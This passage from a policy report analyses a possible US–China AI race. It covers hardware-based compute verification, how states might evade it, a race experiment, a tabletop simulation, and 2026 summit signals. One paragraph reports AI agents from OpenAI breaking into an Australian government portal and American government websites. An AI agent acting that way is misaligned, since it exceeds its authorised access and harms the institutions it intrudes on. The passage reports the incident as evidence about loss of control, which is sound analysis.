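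States would also have to know where all the chips are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a gradual approach in which countries would first require verification hardware in some data centers as a condition of American chip exports, and later use it to check that nobody was carrying out very large training runs without international approval. Inspectors might start with leading laboratories, but would soon have to cover other sites in case a laboratory ran a secret project elsewhere. They would also have to monitor chip factories and keep a register of powerful AI chips.

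The most promising methods check a computation without revealing it. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Each side could inspect the code, which then ran on private data from more than one organization without exposing any organization's data to the others. It relied on a family of techniques that includes confidential computing, a commercial technology built into recent Nvidia chips that keeps data secret during processing. Harack thinks this approach could already work at scale for commercial AI. But its designers did not build it to withstand an attack by a great power, and he would not trust it with state secrets.

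Harack's proposed alternative, verifiable confidential computing, has three steps. While a state runs its computations in private, special hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which identify data without revealing it. Later, the state brings the data to a neutral data center that both sides oversee, and the commitments show whether it is the original data. Programs that both sides trust then check whether the computation followed the rules and release only the result. The other side can keep its tests secret too, so the state can't prepare its models to pass them. He estimates that a robust system of this kind would still need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

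The hardware must also be trustworthy. Aarne and Petrie note suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, and states might suspect similar flaws in verification chips. Two rival blocs could each make a processor for the device, which would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors could also test random samples. If they examined one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but less than a 10 percent chance of catching a batch of 100. Sampling could help prevent the training of a forbidden model, which would take many chips, but it would probably miss the single chip that might be enough to copy a finished model out of the system.

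### How a state could cheat

Daley separates several threats that people often treat as one. A hidden chip cluster is a problem of detection. Splitting a training run across several companies or countries is a problem of accounting, since each part may be legal on its own. Better algorithms are harder to deal with, because a state could obey a limit on computation and still get a model the limit was meant to prevent. Newer models can also gain abilities by doing more computation each time someone uses them, without new training. A limit on training would therefore have to change as the technology did.

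Aarne and Petrie add that a state could stockpile older chips without the verification hardware, or secretly make new ones, and train a forbidden model on them. Inspections of registered data centers would not detect this training. Aarne and Petrie would rely on intelligence agencies to look for violations, as governments already do for nuclear weapons.

Better analysis can help both inspectors and spies. Harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. States must also consider what a rival might learn from the same records with future AI. Daley expects these worries to reinforce one another. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand more intrusive inspections,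 which increase the fear of espionage.

He therefore wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else it might reveal, and lets the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole system against a hostile government. Even an effective system might discover a forbidden run only after the state has finished the model and copied it, which Daley writes would be too late to serve as a warning.

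Governments also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments. The treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests, which would have required inspections. Opponents of an AI agreement could cite any conceivable way of cheating as proof that verification was inadequate, but the payoffs don't require monitors to catch every violation. In the running example with a 10 percent shared risk, monitors who missed three out of four violations would still cut the confidence each state needs from 69 to 39 percent. A government that insisted on near-certain detection could therefore reject an agreement that was in its own interest.

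## How people and governments behave in such games

Governments may demand more certainty than the payoffs require, and they may not weigh payoffs this way at all. Researchers can test how people choose by setting the payoffs in a game and watching what players do. With real governments, researchers have to infer the payoffs from what leaders say and do.

### A race for points

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyzed the choices of 338 people playing online in pairs. Each player ran a company racing a rival for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and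 the Safe player 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, for an average of nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose every point. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

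Taken alone, each round is Deadlock. Unsafe pays more whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. The setback can reverse this over a whole race. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 50 + 9 = 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe get 50 + 18 = 68 each if they avoid a setback. Mutual Safe play is therefore better once the maximum risk exceeds

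1 − 59/68 = 13 percent

A player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe gets 121.6 points before allowing for the risk, and the rival gets 5.4. These figures produce a different game in each group. The last column shows how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | CC | DC | DD | CD | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
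| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt, critical confidence 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt, critical confidence 3% | 56% |

No group played a prisoner's dilemma, which would need a maximum risk between 13 and 51 percent.

The last two rows are surprising because the 60 percent and 90 percent groups chose Unsafe equally often. A player in the 60 percent group had good reason to choose Unsafe unless fairly sure that the rival would choose Safe, while a player in the 90 percent group had almost no reason to. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would lead players to choose Safe more often.

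Real players could also switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, which sharpens the prediction. Someone who chooses Unsafe once and Safe ever after finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, this carries a 7 percent chance of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 103. Choosing Safe regardless of what the rival does is therefore never a stable strategy. The researchers added two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. In the enlarged game, players in equilibrium always choose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60 percent and always choose Safe at 90 percent, but participants did not behave this way at either risk level.

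Participants may not have cared much about the points. Fifty-nine points were worth £1.18, and the instructions stressed supremacy, so some people may have played to win the race. Many choices also look close to random. The study's model of how strategies spread fits the data best when players respond only weakly to payoffs and sometimes switch strategies at random.

The lowest-risk group chose Unsafe more often than the others, as the payoffs would suggest. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this comparison.) But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the 60-percent-risk group. The differences between groups are no longer statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

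Jervis believed that changing the payoffs changes how often people cooperate, and cited laboratory prisoner's dilemma experiments, including those of Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, as support. The race experiment provides little support for this view. It suggests that a government might behave much as before even after learning that a catastrophe is much more likely than it had thought.

### Following the rival

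The rival's previous move predicted players' choices better than the size of the risk did. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people often copy each other this way in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Participants' willingness to gamble, which they measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

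This result is weaker than it looks. Paired players may drift toward Unsafe together without either causing the other's choice. In the researchers' preplanned regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times higher, and the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers warn against reading the associations as causal.

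The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This estimate is significant only in regressions that include the player's first move, and barely so there. By contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

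The experiment also differs from an AI race because a setback wiped out only the points of the player who had it, whereas an AI accident could harm both sides. If a single setback had wiped out both players' points, the critical confidence would have been 71 percent at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 12 percent at 90 percent. These figures aren't very different from those in the table, but people may feel differently about a danger that someone else's choices can create for them.

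Simulation games come closer to the politics of an AI race but give less rigorous evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that ran from 2020 to 2024. Players play governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, trying to build radically transformative AI. An independent interviewer questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen in almost 200 hours of play.

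Players usually raced. Those playing companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Cooperation mostly came about when a government took over its companies or formed partnerships with them. A government that can't hold back its own companies resembles Jervis's hunter who can't resist a rabbit. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down.

Races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. These players considered being left behind worse than the risks of a war. The facilitators came to think a good outcome often requires an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and nondemocratic governments. They also grew more accepting of China winning the race if such an agreement was in place.

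A guarantee of this kind would raise CD and so reduce fear, but only if the government trusted it. The players who wanted guarantees often deceived one another.

All of this evidence comes from the memories of the game's facilitators, who ran it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks. The rules start the players in something like a race, so the game can't show whether governments would begin one. Players' own politics also affected how they played. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

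### The payoffs that leaders perceive

Real governments are not assigned payoffs, and Jervis argued that their leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which may not match their actual situation. He called this their subjective security. Leaders differ in two parts of it, how much they will give up to be a little safer and how threatening they find a particular rival. In this report's terms, the first affects how bad CD seems to them and the second affects *p*, the probability they give to the rival's restraint.

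Jervis's example is British and French policy toward Germany between the world wars. France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did. Just after the First World War, it was also willing to sacrifice more for security, so it kept a larger army and moved quickly against any German assertiveness. Jervis declined to say which country had judged correctly. High demands for security can set off arms races, as France's may have done in the 1920s, but low demands can leave a state poorly armed and trying to conciliate an aggressor.

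The number of possible enemies matters too. As First Lord of the Admiralty, Winston Churchill worried about small countries that were buying large warships, because some might join an alliance against Britain. "It is sport to them. It is death to us," he wrote. A government that feared many AI powers would need more reassurance than one that feared a single rival, and an agreement with only one of those powers would not provide it.

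Leaders may also value arms for reasons unrelated to security. Jervis mentions pressure from a military-industrial complex, which makes cooperation especially hard even for states that want to preserve the status quo. This effect is much larger for AI, because a state also expects the technology it would race to build to make its citizens richer.

Suppose a government in the running example values the economic benefits of racing at 0.5, whether or not its rival races. At a shared risk of 10 percent, racing against a restrained rival is then worth 3.1 instead of 2.6. This is more than the 3 from mutual restraint, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. If the government saw no danger and valued the benefits at more than 2, it would prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, and the game would be Deadlock.

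Domestic pressure can work in the other direction. Jervis thought pressing concerns at home make arms more costly, so a state acts as if it were less vulnerable. If voters' objections made racing worth 0.5 less, the critical confidence at a 10 percent risk would fall from 69 to 31 percent. Small changes in what leaders want can therefore determine which game they are playing, even if those changes never appear in a military assessment.

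### Letters, polls and summits

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause depends on the cost of losing control, and they argue that governments are coming to see this cost as higher. They cite a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and attracted over 30,000 signatures, and a statement on extinction risk signed by leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. They also point to polls in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction and 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity.

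In October 2023 the Biden administration ordered developers to share safety test results with it. The next month, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to study AI safety. Roussel and colleagues conclude that the perceived harm of losing control already shapes state policy.

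The letters and polls are weak evidence of this because the people who signed or answered them don't decide whether a state races. The questions also measure worry about AI rather than how people rank the outcomes of a race. Someone can believe that AI threatens humanity and that losing to China would be worse. Public opinion can still matter through elections, because leaders who race could lose votes.

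The official actions come from the relevant people but require them to give up very little. Even a government in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to refuse, since a state can collect test results, fund an institute and sign a declaration while building AI as fast as it can. These actions suggest that officials no longer put the risk at zero, but not that they think it is high enough to make restraint worthwhile. Perceived risk may rise and still stop well short of that threshold. Most of the evidence also comes from American and British institutions, so little can be inferred from it about Beijing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out differences in belief between states, as well as contests within them, such as presidential elections.

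Surveys of officials about a rival's motives would be more useful, because officials are closer to the decision and *p* depends on those motives. Jervis cites one from the 1970s in which 36 percent of American military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

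### Washington and Beijing in the autumn of 2026

Both governments got new evidence about loss of control in 2026. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, AI agents from OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal and several American government websites, and reports of similar episodes at other laboratories followed. Public incidents like these can supply some of the common knowledge that Abraham and colleagues think coordination requires, because each government knows that the other has seen them too. But the harm was small compared with a catastrophe, and a leader could take the incidents as a warning about AI in general or as proof that one company was careless. Laboratories' reports on their own systems also reflect what the laboratories have learned, and officials may draw different conclusions from them.

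American and Chinese officials discussed AI that September during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump then hosted Xi in Washington, but the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House did say that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name is misleading, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

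In a November speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. On November 16, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. Three days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterward they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

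Most of these signs fit more than one game.

| Sign | Why a state in a stag hunt might do this | Why a state in a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock might |
|---|---|---|
| Xi asks for joint work to keep AI under human control | It wants its rival to know that it would restrain | A rival that slows down is easier to catch or beat |
| A channel for warnings about AI incidents | A small first step builds confidence | It limits the damage from accidents while both race |
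| An exchange of testing methods | It fears its rival's accidents as well as its own | It fears its rival's accidents as well as its own |
| Humans involved in military decisions | It wants to show that it can keep an agreement | It wants to control its own forces anyway |
| American restrictions on chips | It doubts that its rival will restrain | It wants a longer lead |
| Trump rejects international regulation of AI | It doubts that others would obey the rules | It prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint |

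Public statements deserve the least weight. Jervis argued that a state that wants its rival to cooperate should play down what it would gain by exploiting the rival and what it would lose by being exploited, and should stress the benefits of cooperation and the harm a breakdown would do. A state that meant to race alone would have the same reasons to say these things.

Xi's statements follow this advice. Veja quotes him asking the two countries to strengthen their coordination so that AI always remains under human control. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that in July he had said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and had offered to help developing countries build up their own AI. But sharing AI widely is different from slowing it down. Sharing would reduce the value of an American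 lead, a result China would want in any of the games, and it would give Washington more of Churchill's small powers to worry about.

Trump's statements are harder to explain as reassurance. He told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" to manage, and that the United States led the world in it. He also said that Washington opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". If he meant this literally, he would refuse even a treaty that reliably bound China, as a player in Deadlock would. Refusing would also make sense for someone who thought the danger was very low, as in the experiment's 10 percent group, where two players who raced did better than two who were careful.

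He may have meant less than this. "Globalist" suggests that he was objecting to international bodies, and he had already accepted a dialogue with China alone. He could also have been speaking to American companies and voters, or pretending to be unworried to bargain, as in Chicken. But *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, so the remark was not a slip.

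The military understanding shows little about either side's payoffs. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor it. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition". The promise may still become hard to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that under the pressure of war, commanders on any side could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

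The plan to exchange testing methods is more revealing, although both columns of the table give the same explanation for it. A government would have no reason to make its rival's models safer if it thought an accident would harm only the country that caused it. So the plan suggests that American officials think at least part of the danger is shared, though they may still think the risk is too small to make the game a stag hunt.

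The chip restrictions are the costliest of these actions, since American companies lose sales. They also came only days before the summit. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. This is fearful language, but he also said that China's chipmakers were probably many years behind. Jervis would expect a state with that large a lead to feel able to wait and see what its rival does. Jervis also observed that leaders who don't understand the security dilemma think money is the only cost of arming, so they add to their strength whenever they are in doubt.

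Chinese buyers have ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington still allows them to buy, which Bessent attributed to China's effort to make its own. Jervis's account of coercion predicts something like this. If a state can't make a breakdown of cooperation the worst outcome for its rival, the rival can respond to coercion by refusing to cooperate, and may eventually see the state as aggressive. China's effort could also be ordinary industrial policy. Either way, if China made its own chips, it would have less to lose from a race and would be harder to monitor through the chip trade.

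On balance, the evidence from Washington fits a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock better than a stag hunt, mainly because Trump's statements are consistent with the chip restrictions. Beijing's signals seem to fit a stag hunt, but they are mostly statements that a country trying to catch up would make anyway. If both readings are right, the outcome is still a race, because one state that will race whatever the other does is enough to start one.

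Washington's payoffs could change with its politics. After the Shenzhen summit, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay warning that humans might lose control of far more capable systems. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her view is not evidence of the administration's, but a Congress that agreed with her would make it harder for any president to race.

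In mid-November, according to Veja, the two governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel, and Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in December. The dialogue could provide better evidence of the governments' payoffs if it went beyond exchanging information. A promise not to release a model until it had passed agreed tests would slow each side down in the race. A government that made and kept such a promise would reveal far more about its payoffs than one that set up a telephone line.
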